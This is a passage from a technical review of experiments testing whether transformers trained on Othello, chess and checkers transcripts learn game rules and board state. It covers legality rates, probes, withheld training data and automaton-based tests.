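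With random play and ten legal moves, the same uncertainty gives the corner a probability of 0.6 × 1/10 = 6%, while the move that is certain to be legal gets 10% and now ranks first. Top-1 legality is therefore an easier test for a model of random play, because its top-ranked moves tend to be the ones most certain to be legal. Part of the gap between 0.01% and 5.17% could arise even if both networks tracked the board equally well. However, probes recover the board more accurately from the random-play network.

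The random-play Othello network also trained on about 180 times as many games as the expert-play one, so Li and colleagues' comparison cannot show whether the kind of game or the number of games caused the difference in errors.

### Sixteen million human chess games

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the Othello network trained on expert games did poorly because it had too few of them. Human chess games are far more plentiful, so he downloaded 16 million from Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello set.

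He trained one network with eight layers and 25 million parameters, and another with 16 layers and 50 million. Both read the games one character at a time in the notation players use, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with a vocabulary of 32 characters. They had to learn how to write a move as well as which moves the rules allow. The 16-layer network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time and the 8-layer network's 99.6%. (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, quote 99.8% for a chess network with the same design as Othello-GPT, which has eight layers.)

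In a separate check, Karvonen sampled five moves at temperature 1 in each of 5,000 positions. Of the larger network's moves, 99.9% were legal, so it gives very little probability to illegal moves in such positions. He also compared 100 of the games it played with the training set, and by the 20th move none matched a training game.

These results show that networks can achieve a high rate of legal moves without training on randomly played games. They are consistent with the idea that Li and colleagues' expert network had too little data, but don't prove it, because chess and Othello differ in more than the number of available games. The improvement over Toshniwal and colleagues' 97.7% also cannot be attributed to data alone. Karvonen used 80 times as many games, but his networks also chose which piece to move, and they could choose pawns.

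### Checkers

The same approach gave a very different result in *CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024). Checkers uses the 32 dark squares of the board, and players capture by jumping over an opposing piece. Most official rules make captures compulsory, so if a capture is available, every non-capturing move is illegal. The researchers trained networks of one to eight layers on 22,607 human games and on 16 million random-play games, again one character at a time.

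Each network wrote 100 games, which a rule engine checked for legality. One wrong character made a whole game invalid. After 600,000 training steps on human games, the networks with four and eight layers wrote only valid games. The two-layer network wrote valid games 93% of the time, and the one-layer network never did.

The networks trained on random play did much worse than those trained on human games, although their training set was about 700 times larger. They produced legal moves only "in ranges of 100", while the eight-layer network trained on human games produced 4,808 across its 100 games. This is the reverse of the Othello result.

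Memorisation could explain much of the success with human games. At 100 sequences per step, 600,000 training steps are enough to go through the 22,607 human games more than 2,600 times, but the random-play games fewer than four times. The networks generated the test games themselves, and Joshi and colleagues do not report checking whether those games copied the training data. A network that reproduced human games from memory would get a perfect score. The human-game result is therefore weak evidence about unseen games, even though it is the highest score in any of these experiments.

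### Seven kinds of network on the same Othello games

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained and tested seven language models on Li and colleagues' two data sets: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The largest have 7 billion parameters. They set aside 20,000 games of each kind for validation and testing, and varied the number of training games up to about 113,000 expert games and 23.8 million random-play games.

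Each model has two versions, one pretrained on ordinary text and one trained from scratch. The table gives the percentage of illegal first choices for the versions trained from scratch.

| Model | Expert, 20,000 | Expert, full | Random, 20,000 | Random, 200,000 | Random, 2 million | Random, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 17.7 | 5.6 | 26.8 | 13.6 | 10.4 | < 0.1 |
| Bart | 16.6 | 4.7 | 31.7 | 14.2 | 16.3 | < 0.1 |
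| T5 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 28.7 | 15.7 | 10.1 | < 0.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 23.7 | 21.2 | 7.7 | < 0.1 |
| Llama-2 | 16.5 | 5.7 | 35.4 | 16.9 | 10.2 | < 0.1 |
| Mistral | 14.8 | 4.2 | 34.4 | 17.7 | 8.3 | < 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 17.3 | 5.5 | 37.8 | 20.1 | 9.2 | < 0.1 |

Network design made little difference once there was enough data. With the full random-play set, all seven models made errors in fewer than 0.1% of positions. With only 20,000 games of each kind, every model did better on expert games. Even 2 million random-play games gave higher error rates than 113,000 expert games. Error rates on random play became very low only with the full set, which strongly suggests that the number of games, more than their kind, produced the gap that Li and colleagues found.

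However, the comparison is flawed because the models trained on expert games were tested on expert games, and those trained on random play were tested on random games. Experts repeat popular openings and avoid many strange positions, so their games are probably easier to predict. Finding out which kind of game is better for learning the rules would require testing each model on both kinds. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* comes closer to this test for chess, with 500,000 training games of each kind and opponents that search for moves the model will answer illegally.

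The effect of data size is also uneven. For GPT-2, increasing the number of random-play games tenfold, from 200,000 to 2 million, reduced errors only from 13.6% to 10.4%. A further increase of about twelve times reduced them to less than 0.1%. If every run went through its data the same number of times, the largest runs also trained for about twelve times longer, which may account for some of the drop. In a few cases, errors rose with more data. Bart's error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.3% between 200,000 and 2 million games, and the text-trained version of Flan-T5 went from 25.4% with 20,000 games to 45.0% with 200,000. The table does not give the spread over repeated runs, so small differences between models mean little.

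Earlier training on text often made the results worse. With the full expert set, GPT-2's error rate was 13.6% with text training and 5.6% without it, and Bart's was 13.7% and 4.7%. Mistral improved slightly, from 4.2% without text training to 3.3% with it. For Llama-2 and Mistral, Yuan and Søgaard trained only a small add-on and kept the original weights fixed, but they do not explain what those fixed weights contained in the versions without text training.

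### Two moves at a time

Yuan and Søgaard also asked the models to generate two moves in a row. With the full random-play set and no text training, error rates rose from less than 0.1% to 2.8–5.5%. With the full expert set, they rose from 3.6–5.7% to 21.9–28.1%.

This is far more than the extra move alone would explain. If each move had an independent 0.1% chance of being illegal, a pair would contain an illegal move about 0.2% of the time. At GPT-2's expert error rate of 5.6%, a pair would contain one about 11% of the time, but the reported two-move error is 28.1%.

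The paper connects the increase with strategy and long-term planning. But a model that knows the board after its first move needs no plan to make a legal second move. It only has to find a legal move on that board, as in the one-move test. The result is also hard to reconcile with Vafa and colleagues' finding that the original expert Othello-GPT wrote only valid games. The increase may come from how the models generated the second move. The paper's formula for this is ambiguous, because one part makes the second move depend only on the original transcript, while another includes the move generated in between. A model that had to choose its second move without knowing its first would make many more errors. Until the procedure is clear, the two-move figures are weak evidence that the models fail to follow the board.

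### Do different networks learn the same features?

In the second half of the study, Yuan and Søgaard examine the networks' internal representations. They argue that a probe may pick up accidental correlations and reveals little about how a network arranges information overall, so they compare networks with one another instead.

The researchers gave two models the same Othello transcripts and recorded the activations in each model's last layer. They then looked for a linear map W from one model's activations, F₁, to the other's, F₂, by minimizing the distance ‖WF₁ − F₂‖. The supervised version uses activations from 1,000 games, matched by game and move. The unsupervised version uses two unmatched collections of activations. A second network is trained to distinguish mapped activations from real ones, while the map is trained to make them indistinguishable. Translation software uses the same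 technique to match words between two languages without a dictionary.

After mapping, the researchers measured the cosine similarity of the activations, which is 100% when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Across seven pairs of models, it ranged from 69.2% to 93.1% in the supervised version and from 72.6% to 97.2% in the unsupervised version. The networks therefore seem to arrange much of their information about a game in similar ways, despite their different designs.

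It is less certain that this information is the board. Two networks could also resemble each other because both represent the move number, the last move or the squares already played, or because they predict similar next moves. This last explanation is more likely in the last layer, which is closest to the prediction. Yuan and Søgaard report no comparison with untrained networks, which would show how much similarity arises without learning. They also used models trained on only 20,000 games. GPT-2's error rate was 17.7% or 26.8% with that much training data, so the comparison does not cover the models that make almost no illegal moves.

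Some of the figures are puzzling. For Bart and T5 trained on expert games, similarity was lower with matched activations (69.2%) than without them (85.2%), even though the matches gave the supervised method more information. The abstract also mentions up to 99% "accuracy" for unsupervised matching, but the highest similarity in the table is 97.2%, and cosine similarity is not a percentage of correct answers.

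The researchers also took the square a model rated most likely to come next and looked for the squares whose learned vectors were most similar to its own. In the examples they show for their two best models, the most similar vector belonged to a neighbouring square. The tokens contain no information about which squares are neighbours, so the networks must have learned this from the games. This shows that they learned part of the board's layout, but not that they track the discs on it.

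### What unseen games rule out

Memorised transcripts cannot explain Othello-GPT's 0.01% error rate, because most of its test positions come after the game has diverged from every game in training. Some of the same boards may still occur in training games that reach them through a different order of moves. But the network's input is only the moves, so to use those games it would have to treat the two orders as equivalent, which requires more than storing transcripts.

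An unseen game still usually comes from the same source as the training games. In the chess test with different pieces, the transcripts stayed the same and only the named piece changed, yet illegal answers rose from 2.3% to 8.1%. A high rate of legal moves on new games can therefore depend on people continuing to make familiar kinds of move. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), which trains chess models to imitate individual grandmasters, attributes the illegal moves such models still make partly to overfitting and partly to shifts away from the training data. It tests a second stage of training that rewards legal moves directly, because ordinary next-token training does not.

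Concluding from legal moves that a model represents the board internally also requires further evidence, because testing on unseen games does not rule out every shortcut. Karvonen and colleagues infer that their chess and Othello networks represent the board from earlier studies of the activations as well as from legal play.

Poor legality also does not prove that a network fails to represent the board. The checkers networks trained on random play rarely generated a valid game, but probes recovered the board from their activations about as accurately as from those of the networks trained on human games.

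## Withholding parts of the game and changing its rules

A new game can differ from every training game and still consist of familiar move sequences. For example, when a white bishop on g5 takes a knight on f6, Black often recaptures with the pawn on g7. A model that has learned only to follow g5f6 with g7f6 will make a legal move in thousands of games outside its training data, without any information about the rest of the board. The move will be illegal only when the pawn has already left g7 or when the capture would leave Black's king in check.

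Tang (2026) argues in *Generalization or Memorization?* that pattern-matching largely explains the high benchmark scores of language models trained on chess. Part of the evidence is that a model with 25 million parameters, trained only on positions paired with their best moves, outscored a chess model with 3 billion parameters on 600 checkmate puzzles. The puzzles therefore do not require a large model with broad chess training, but the scores do not show what method either model uses.

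*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) defines memorisation as accuracy on inputs like those in training, and generalisation as accuracy on inputs from a different distribution. These definitions describe test conditions more than mechanisms. A model that had learned the exact rules would also do well on familiar positions, so only unfamiliar positions can distinguish learning the rules from memorising the training data.

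Researchers can construct positions that are unfamiliar to a model. Pleiss and colleagues placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, and found that general-purpose models proposed illegal moves far more often on these boards than in well-known openings. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses seven sets of positions that could not have come from the training distribution. Some are from Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank, and others are from Horde, in which White has 36 pawns.

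Researchers who train their own model can choose its training games. They can leave out an opening or every use of a rule, or mix in games played under conflicting rules.

### An opening that never appears in training

In Li and colleagues' labelling of the Othello board, Black can open at C5, D6, E3 or F4. The researchers replaced their usual random-play training set with 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. This removed a quarter of the game tree. The model trained on this skewed set had a top-1 error of 0.02%, compared with 0.01% for the model trained on the usual set.

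Li and colleagues write that the model had seen none of the test sequences, which suggests that they tested it only on games opening with C5. If they instead used the ordinary test set, about a quarter of the games would open with C5. An error rate of 0.05% on those games and 0.01% on the rest would give the same average, so the model did well on the withheld opening in either case.

They conclude that "pure sequence memorization" cannot explain the result. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* similarly takes the result to rule out recall of continuations the model has seen. A network that had only stored transcripts would have none beginning with C5, so it would have no games to copy from the first move, whereas in the ordinary test it would run out around the eleventh.

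Some of the boards still appear in training, however. If Black plays C5, White C6 and Black D6, the position is the same as after D6, C6, C5. Black has discs on C5, D4, D5, E5 and D6, and White has discs on C6 and E4. The second order opens with D6, so it remains in the training games.

Different orders of moves in Othello can lead to the same board. In the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences, Brobecker (2006) counts 56 sequences of three moves in *Number of possible Reversi games at the end of the n-th ply* and 54 resulting boards in *Number of different Othello positions at the end of the n-th ply*. Only one of the 14 three-move sequences that begin with C5 reaches a board that another opening also reaches.

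The overlap grows quickly. After 13 moves there are 18.4 billion sequences but only 3.8 billion boards. According to OEIS's *Number of Othello positions with unique realization*, 1.1 billion of these boards can be reached by only one sequence, so about 94% of 13-move sequences share their final board with at least one other sequence. The lists count all openings together, so they don't show how many boards from C5 games also occur in games that open with D6, E3 or F4.

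Li and colleagues acknowledge the overlap in a footnote. Their narrow conclusion still holds, because the network sees only moves and stored transcripts would not help it. But the test does not show how the network handles entirely new boards.

The skewed set also doesn't withhold any of the game's rules. Games that open with D6 can include C5 two moves later, as in the example above, so the training data still includes examples of discs flipping along the lines through that square. Every C5 game is the mirror image of a D6 game, although the network could use this only if it had learned the symmetry. A network that had learned many local regularities from the other three openings could still produce legal moves after C5.

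### Chess games without a check

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld every example of one use of a chess rule. They took rated Lichess games between players rated at least 1,500 and kept only the 9.1% in which nobody is ever in check, which left no examples of a check, a reply to a check or a checkmate. They trained networks of 9.7 million to 163 million parameters on these games alone, with one token per move.

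Games without a check contain evidence about half of the king-safety rule, that a player may not *put* their own king under attack. In these games, kings never step onto attacked squares, and pinned pieces never leave the line they are blocking. The games contain no evidence about the other half, that a player may not *leave* their king under attack, because no player ever has to move while in check.

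A chess move is illegal if it leaves the player's own king under attack. This rule forbids both exposing the king and ignoring a check, so a network that had learned it would need no examples of check. But because the training games contain no checks, they also fit an imaginary version of chess in which players may not expose their king but can ignore an attack on it. The experiment therefore shows how the network extends what it learned to a case that its training data don't determine.

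Marosi and Antal cut off 2,000 games kept out of training at the first check, which gave 1,704 positions with a recorded reply. A player can respond to a check by moving the king to a safe square, capturing the attacking piece or sometimes blocking the line of an attacking rook, bishop or queen. The comparison networks were the same size but trained on ordinary games, and were taken from a stage of training where they predicted moves before the first check about as well as the tested networks did.

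The table gives the legal probability mass at these positions and the results of a second test, which uses pairs of boards.

| Parameters | Legal mass, no-check games | Legal mass, ordinary games | Board pairs, no-check games | Board pairs, ordinary games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 45.3% | 84.7% | 64.6% | 93.3% |
| 24 million | 47.7% | 88.7% | 69.7% | 96.0% |
| 64 million | 50.7% | 90.8% | 74.9% | 97.2% |
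| 163 million | 51.8% | 90.3% | 77.5% | 96.9% |

About half of the replies sampled from the no-check networks would be illegal. Marosi and Antal analysed such illegal moves in a related network with 64 million parameters. It received ordinary games as input, but its training loss left out every move made in check. When in check, this network gave 48% of its probability to illegal moves that would have been legal without the check. The fully trained network gave such moves 2%.

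The board-pair test checks whether the network responds to the position or merely favours certain moves. Take two boards on which the same piece, on the same square, has the same two moves available, A and B. On the first board, A ends the check and B leaves the king attacked, while on the second it is the other way round. Neither move captures anything or gives check. If h₁ and h₂ are the transcripts leading to the two boards, the researchers compare

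d(h) = log p(A | h) − log p(B | h)

which equals the difference between the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The network passes if d(h₁) is positive and d(h₂) is negative.

A ranking that ignores the board gives the same result for both boards in a pair, so it never passes. Guessing with a separate coin toss for each board would give a 25% pass rate. The no-check networks passed on 65% to 78% of pairs, so they use the position to separate safe moves from unsafe ones. But the 18,701 pairs come from only 1,162 games. When each game could appear in only one pair, 398 pairs remained, and the pass rates fell to between 57% and 72%.

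A weaker version of the test requires only that d(h₁) be greater than d(h₂). A network that ignored the board would score 50%, and the no-check networks scored 91% to 95%. In many of the pairs they failed on the stricter test, changing the board shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but not enough to overcome a general preference for A or B.

Many of the moves in these pairs may be king moves, and a network already learns from ordinary positions that kings avoid attacked squares. Marosi and Antal therefore ran another comparison that excluded king moves, pairing a move that blocks the check with an unsafe move of the same piece. The no-check networks gave the block a higher probability in 77% to 83% of cases, and the ordinary networks did so in 96% to 98%. Ranking the moves by their frequency in the training games favored the block in 56% of cases. So the no-check networks had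 also learned something about blocking, but less reliably than the ordinary networks.

According to the abstract, a network with no explicit training on replies to check ranked the legal replies almost as well as a network that had this training. The ranking shows how well a network predicts human choices among legal moves, not whether it can tell legal moves from illegal ones. The rule engine first removes the illegal moves, and the network is then scored on whether the most probable remaining reply is the one the player chose. The no-check networks matched the player in 65% to 68% of positions and the ordinary ones in 68% to 71%, while a random legal reply would match in 29%.

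Without examples, the networks learned which squares are safe for the king and, less reliably, which moves shield it. They did not learn that a player in check must get out of it. Larger networks did better on the board pairs, but legal mass rose by only 6.5 percentage points from the smallest network to the largest.

Some of this knowledge came from positions where the king was not in check but a normal-looking move would expose it. In another experiment with the 9.7-million-parameter networks, Marosi and Antal excluded the moves played in such positions from the training loss. This reduced their estimate of what the networks learn about check from the rest of the games by 63%. Excluding a random 28.7% of positions reduced it by 33%, and excluding a random 15.7% reduced it by 19%.

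The networks also learned the missing part quickly. When the researchers began including moves made in check in the related 64-million-parameter network's loss, the probability it gave to moves that ignored the check fell from 48% to 14% within eight training steps. They also trained networks on a false rule, made by shuffling the labels of the correct moves. The false rule was about as hard to learn from scratch as the true one, but the same partly trained networks needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the false rule as the true one. The earlier training had therefore prepared them specifically for the true rule.

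Another test suggests that the networks had not learned one general rule about protecting the king. The researchers further trained the smallest no-check network on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which no piece can block. Legal mass at other knight checks rose from 57% to 90%. At positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 39% to 35%, as it did after training on the same number of ordinary moves. Training on forced blocks raised legal mass at those positions to 89% but lowered it slightly at knight checks, from 57% to 55%.

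If the network used a single test for whether a move leaves the king attacked, practice with one kind of check should have helped with the other. But the new examples may have taught it only to move the king or capture the checking piece, since those are the only legal replies to a knight check. Those replies are wrong when only a block is legal. Each result also comes from one training run, and only 92 test positions required a block.

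Removing games with checks changed the training data in other ways. The remaining games average 43 moves, compared with 70 for games with a check, so they probably include fewer endgames. Matching the networks on their predictions before the first check reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

### Two sets of rules in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on games with different rules, without withholding any part of the games. They define a game as three parts, g = (B₀, V, U). B₀ is the starting board. V is the validation rule, which takes a board and returns the legal moves. U is the update rule, which takes a board and a move and returns the next board. To find the legal moves after a transcript, a program starts from B₀, applies U once for each move, and then applies V to the resulting board.

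They compared ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, with three variants:

- NoMidFlip has the same starting board and validation rule as Classic, but a move flips only the two discs at the ends of an outflanked row.
- DelFlank starts with the discs spread out. Players may move next to any disc of their own colour, and outflanked discs disappear from the board.
- Iago has the same rules as Classic, but a different token for each square.

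Suppose three white discs stand on B1, C1 and D1 with a black disc on A1, and Black plays E1. In Classic all three white discs turn black, but in NoMidFlip the middle one, C1, stays white, which can change which moves are legal later. When an outflanked row has only one or two discs, the same discs flip in both games.

NoMidFlip is a useful control because it differs from Classic only in how discs flip. A shortcut that predicts legal squares from the list of moves, without tracking flips, would predict the same squares in both games from the same moves, so it would be wrong in at least one game wherever their legal moves differ.

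The researchers trained eight-layer networks on either 20 million games of one kind or 40 million split equally between two kinds. The transcripts have no label for the game, so the network has to infer it from the moves.

Scoring is harder when a transcript is valid in two games with different legal moves. Accepting any move that is legal in either game would let a network pass by always following Classic on such transcripts. Chawla and colleagues instead calculate how likely each game is. Since the training games choose uniformly among legal moves, the probability of a transcript s under game g is the product of 1/(number of legal moves) over its turns. Both games are equally common in training, so

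P(g | s) = P(s | g) ÷ (sum of P(s | g′) over both games)

The ideal probability of the next move x is then the average of its probabilities in the two games, weighted by how likely each game is:

P(x | s) = sum over both games of P(g | s) × P(x | s, g)

As an invented example, suppose both games are equally likely after some transcript. Classic allows ten moves and NoMidFlip eight, and seven moves are legal in both. Each shared move should get 0.5/10 + 0.5/8 = 11.25%. The three moves legal only in Classic should get 5% each, and the one legal only in NoMidFlip should get 6.25%.

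The score, α, compares the network's distribution Q with the ideal distribution P:

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) ÷ D(P‖uniform)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all moves, which is zero when P and Q match. A perfect network therefore scores 1, and one that spreads its probability evenly over all 65 moves, including the pass, scores 0. Networks trained on one game averaged between 0.988 and 0.997, and those trained on two averaged between 0.983 and 0.996 on each game.

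These scores are high, but α does not measure how often a network's moves are legal. In a position with ten legal moves, a network that gives 1% of its probability to illegal moves and divides the rest evenly among the legal ones still scores about 0.995. The average can also stay high when a network makes mistakes in the few positions where the two games allow different moves. However, the Classic–NoMidFlip network gave only 0.01% of its probability to moves that were legal only in the wrong game, which is more direct evidence that it applied the right rules.

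### Shared boards and separate rules

Chawla and colleagues then used linear probes to test whether the mixed networks held one board representation or two. A linear probe learns a direction in the network's activations for each fact about the board, such as a square holding a disc of the player whose turn it is. The probes for Classic and NoMidFlip learned almost the same directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. Editing the board representation with the other game's probe changed the network's predictions nearly as reliably as editing it with the correct probe. The network therefore uses mostly the same board representation for both games.

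The directions for Classic and Iago at first looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After the researchers rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity was 0.98. Random directions reached only 0.68 after the same procedure. The network had learned the same arrangement for both games even though the games use different tokens.

A small set of components in the fourth and fifth layers of the Classic–NoMidFlip network handles conflicts between the two games' rules. One of them responds mainly to squares whose contents would differ between the games. The researchers adjusted these components on transcripts that were valid in both games, then measured how the network divided probability between moves legal only in Classic and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Classic's share rose from 48% to 68% when they pushed towards Classic and fell to 1% when they pushed towards NoMidFlip. Switching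 the components off reduced the probability on valid moves from 99.9% to 96.4% and increased that on moves legal only in the wrong game from 0.01% to 1.15%. The network therefore seems to use one shared representation for most of the board, plus a separate signal for which rules apply.

The result was different for Classic and DelFlank. DelFlank usually allows many more moves, so a transcript that stays legal in Classic soon becomes very unlikely to come from DelFlank. Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 of the 20 million DelFlank training games to be valid in both games after five moves, 19 after ten, and at most one beyond move 12. On transcripts valid in both games, the fifth-layer probe was about 99% accurate for the Classic board and about 67% for the DelFlank board. The network had mostly stopped representing the less likely board, even though it was still consistent with the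 transcript.

The researchers trained each network only once, with one design and equal numbers of games from two rule sets. The results therefore do not show what happens when one rule set is rare or when a network has to learn many rule sets.

### How the three controls compare

| Control | What training leaves out | What it still contains | Explanation the result counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
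| Unseen branch | Transcripts that open with C5 | All the rules, and some of the same boards | Recall of stored transcripts |
| Unseen rule application | Every check and every reply to one | Moves that avoid exposing the king | Safe replies copied from examples of check |
| Competing rules | Nothing | Full examples of both games | One prediction rule that ignores how discs flip |

Almost all of the network's moves were legal in the tests with an unseen branch and with competing rules, where training included every rule it needed. Only about half were legal in the test with an unseen rule application. The near-perfect scores therefore show that networks can apply well-practised rules in new games, but not that they can extend a rule to a situation missing from their training.

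The network may have tracked the board correctly and still replied illegally to check, because its training never penalised moves that ignore a check. The board-pair results support this reading, since the same network often gave the safe move the higher probability on both boards.

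## Comparing what the model allows after different move sequences

Most of the tests described so far check one prediction at a time. Vafa and colleagues argue that this measure is fragile, because a model can choose legal moves almost every time even if it has almost no information about the state of the game. They propose comparing the full sequences of moves that a model allows after two different transcripts.

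### A game as a finite automaton

They treat a game as a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite list of states and a table that gives exactly one next state for each combination of state and symbol. In Othello, each state is a possible board together with whose turn it is, and the symbols are the 60 playable squares. An illegal move leads to a reject state with no way out, so a transcript is valid if it never reaches that state.

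Let C(h) be the set of move sequences that can legally follow a transcript h, and let Cₘ(h) be the set that the model allows after h. The model allows a sequence if each move in it has a probability above the threshold ε, given all the moves before it. The model has recovered the automaton if Cₘ(h) = C(h) for every valid transcript h.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton if and only if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every valid transcript. A model that allows exactly the legal sequences also allows exactly the legal single moves, because a single move is a sequence of length one. Conversely, a sequence is legal when each of its moves is legal after the ones before it, and the model likewise allows a sequence when it allows each move in turn. So a model that allows exactly the legal moves at every step also allows exactly the legal sequences.

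This seems to justify testing single moves, but it does not show that a model with few wrong predictions has nearly recovered the automaton.

### Legal moves without a board

Vafa and colleagues invented cumulative Connect-4 to show how much the two can differ. Two players take turns dropping discs into a vertical grid with seven columns. Getting four in a row has no effect, and play continues until the grid is full, so the only illegal move is to choose a full column. The state is the number of discs in each column.

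Now take a model that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever the transcript. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, and it is full in only one of those 1,001 cases. The share of states with no full column is

(1000 ÷ 1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

In all of these states, any column the model outputs is legal. Some of its choices in the remaining states are also legal, which brings its average over all states to 99.9%.

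This model has no information about the board, so its complete games are almost never legal. A legal game has 7,000 moves and uses each column exactly 1,000 times. The chance that 7,000 random choices do this is about one in 100 billion.

### Sequences that separate two positions

Comparing single next moves is not enough to tell positions apart, because different positions usually have the same legal moves and differ only in what is legal later. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, implies that for any two states of an automaton with no redundant states, some sequence is legal from one and illegal from the other. Positions with the same legal continuations count as one state, even if they look different. For example, two finished Othello games with different scores are the same state, because neither allows another move.

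A version of the game with two columns and four rows shows how this works. After the transcript AAAB, column A has room for one more disc and column B for three. After ABBB, column A has room for three and column B for one. In both positions the next move can be A or B, so no single move distinguishes them. The sequence BB does, because it is legal after AAAB but not after ABBB, where the second B would go into a full column.

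The sequences ABB and BAB also separate the two positions at their last move. BB, ABB and BAB form the Myhill–Nerode boundary from the first position to the second, which is the set of sequences that are legal from the first, illegal from the second, and legal from both until the last move. The sequences A, B, AB and BA are legal from both positions and form the interior.

On a larger grid, Vafa and colleagues examine a pair of positions with the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that separates the two positions has only four moves, yet the interior includes about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves that fail to separate them.

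### Distinction and compression

Let B be the true boundary from the position after h₁ to the position after h₂. Let Bₘ be the model's boundary, defined in the same way but using the sequences the model allows instead of the legal ones. Two scores compare them:

boundary recall = (number of sequences in B that the model allows after h₁ but not after h₂) ÷ (number of sequences in B)

boundary precision = (number of sequences in Bₘ that are legal after h₁ but not after h₂) ÷ (number of sequences in Bₘ)

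Suppose a model tracks the tiny game correctly after AAAB but wrongly treats column A as full after ABBB. It allows BB, ABB and BAB after the first transcript and none of them after the second, so its recall is 3/3. Its own boundary consists of A, BA and BB. A and BA are legal in both positions, so only BB correctly separates them, and the model's precision is 1/3.

The distinction test applies both scores to pairs of transcripts that lead to different states. The model that ignores the board has zero recall because it allows the same sequences after every transcript.

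The compression test uses two transcripts that lead to the same state, such as the Othello openings D6, C6, C5 and C5, C6, D6 from the previous section. The same continuations are legal after both, so the true boundary is empty and recall is undefined. Any sequence in the model's boundary is an error. Precision is 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

Compression checks only whether the model is consistent, so a model passes if it makes the same mistakes after both transcripts. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board would score a perfect 1, so the two tests have to be read together.

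A network allows too many continuations to list, so Vafa and colleagues estimate the scores by sampling. For compression, they have the model generate 30 complete continuations after the first transcript, using only moves with a probability above 1%. The pair passes only if every move also has a probability above 1% when the same continuations follow the second transcript. For distinction in Othello, they sample 30 complete continuations from the model and 30 from the rules to approximate the two boundaries.

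### The Othello results

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to Li and colleagues' random-play and expert networks. They ran each test 1,000 times with ε = 0.01.

| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Expert games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random play | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-play network scores close to perfect on all three measures. The expert network almost never allows the same continuations after two transcripts that lead to the same board. The two networks differ much less on single moves, with top-1 error rates of 0.01% for the random-play network and 5.17% for the expert network.

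The compression score of 0.98 is stronger evidence than it may look, because the model must pass about 1,500 checks per pair (30 continuations of about 50 moves each). A check fails if a move falls below the threshold after the second transcript. If checks fail independently with probability d, a pair passes with probability (1 − d)^1500, so a score of 0.98 implies that only about one check in 75,000 fails.

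The same arithmetic makes the expert network's score of zero less damning. A network whose outputs were consistent on 99.5% of moves would still pass only about one pair in 2,000, and its score would round to 0.00.

The test also mostly checks whether the network treats different openings as equivalent when they lead to the same board, and rarely does this for middle games. To find pairs of transcripts with the same board, the researchers simulated 1,000 random games and chose among the boards that at least two of them had reached. The number of possible boards grows so quickly that two of these games will rarely share one after the first ten moves or so. However, the continuations run to the end of the game, so the network has to stay consistent for the remaining moves.

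The paper describes this sampling but gives no separate procedure for the expert network. If that network was also tested on randomly played openings, many of its test positions would have been unlike anything in its training games.

### Forced detours

In a third test, the model plays whole games by choosing its most probable move at each step, but with a fixed probability a program replaces that move with a different legal move. The replacement is either a random legal move (a random detour) or the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability (an adversarial detour). *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* uses adversarial detours against chess models too. The table gives the percentage of Othello games that stayed legal to the end.

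| Chance of replacement | Expert network, random | Expert network, adversarial | Random-play network, random | Random-play network, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 70% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 97% | 99% |
| 25% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 97% |

The random-play network is barely affected even when half of its moves are replaced by the ones it assigns the lowest probability. This fits its training, in which every legal move was equally common, so a replacement move is no more unusual than any other. The expert network fails in nearly every game once 10% of its moves are replaced.

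The expert network's error rate per move may not have changed much when each move had a 10% chance of being replaced, although Vafa and colleagues write that the network "fails immediately". At that level, the network chooses about 54 of the 60 moves itself. If its errors were spread evenly, an error rate of 5.4% per move would leave 5% of games legal, and 5.4% is close to its top-1 error on games between human players. Replacing more moves does seem to raise the error rate. With half the moves replaced, the network chooses only about 30, and its error rate would have to be about 14% to leave 1% of games legal.

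The unusual result is therefore the 100% without detours. A network that always plays its most probable move is deterministic, so if every game began from the starting position, it would have produced the same game each time, and the 100% would describe a single legal game.

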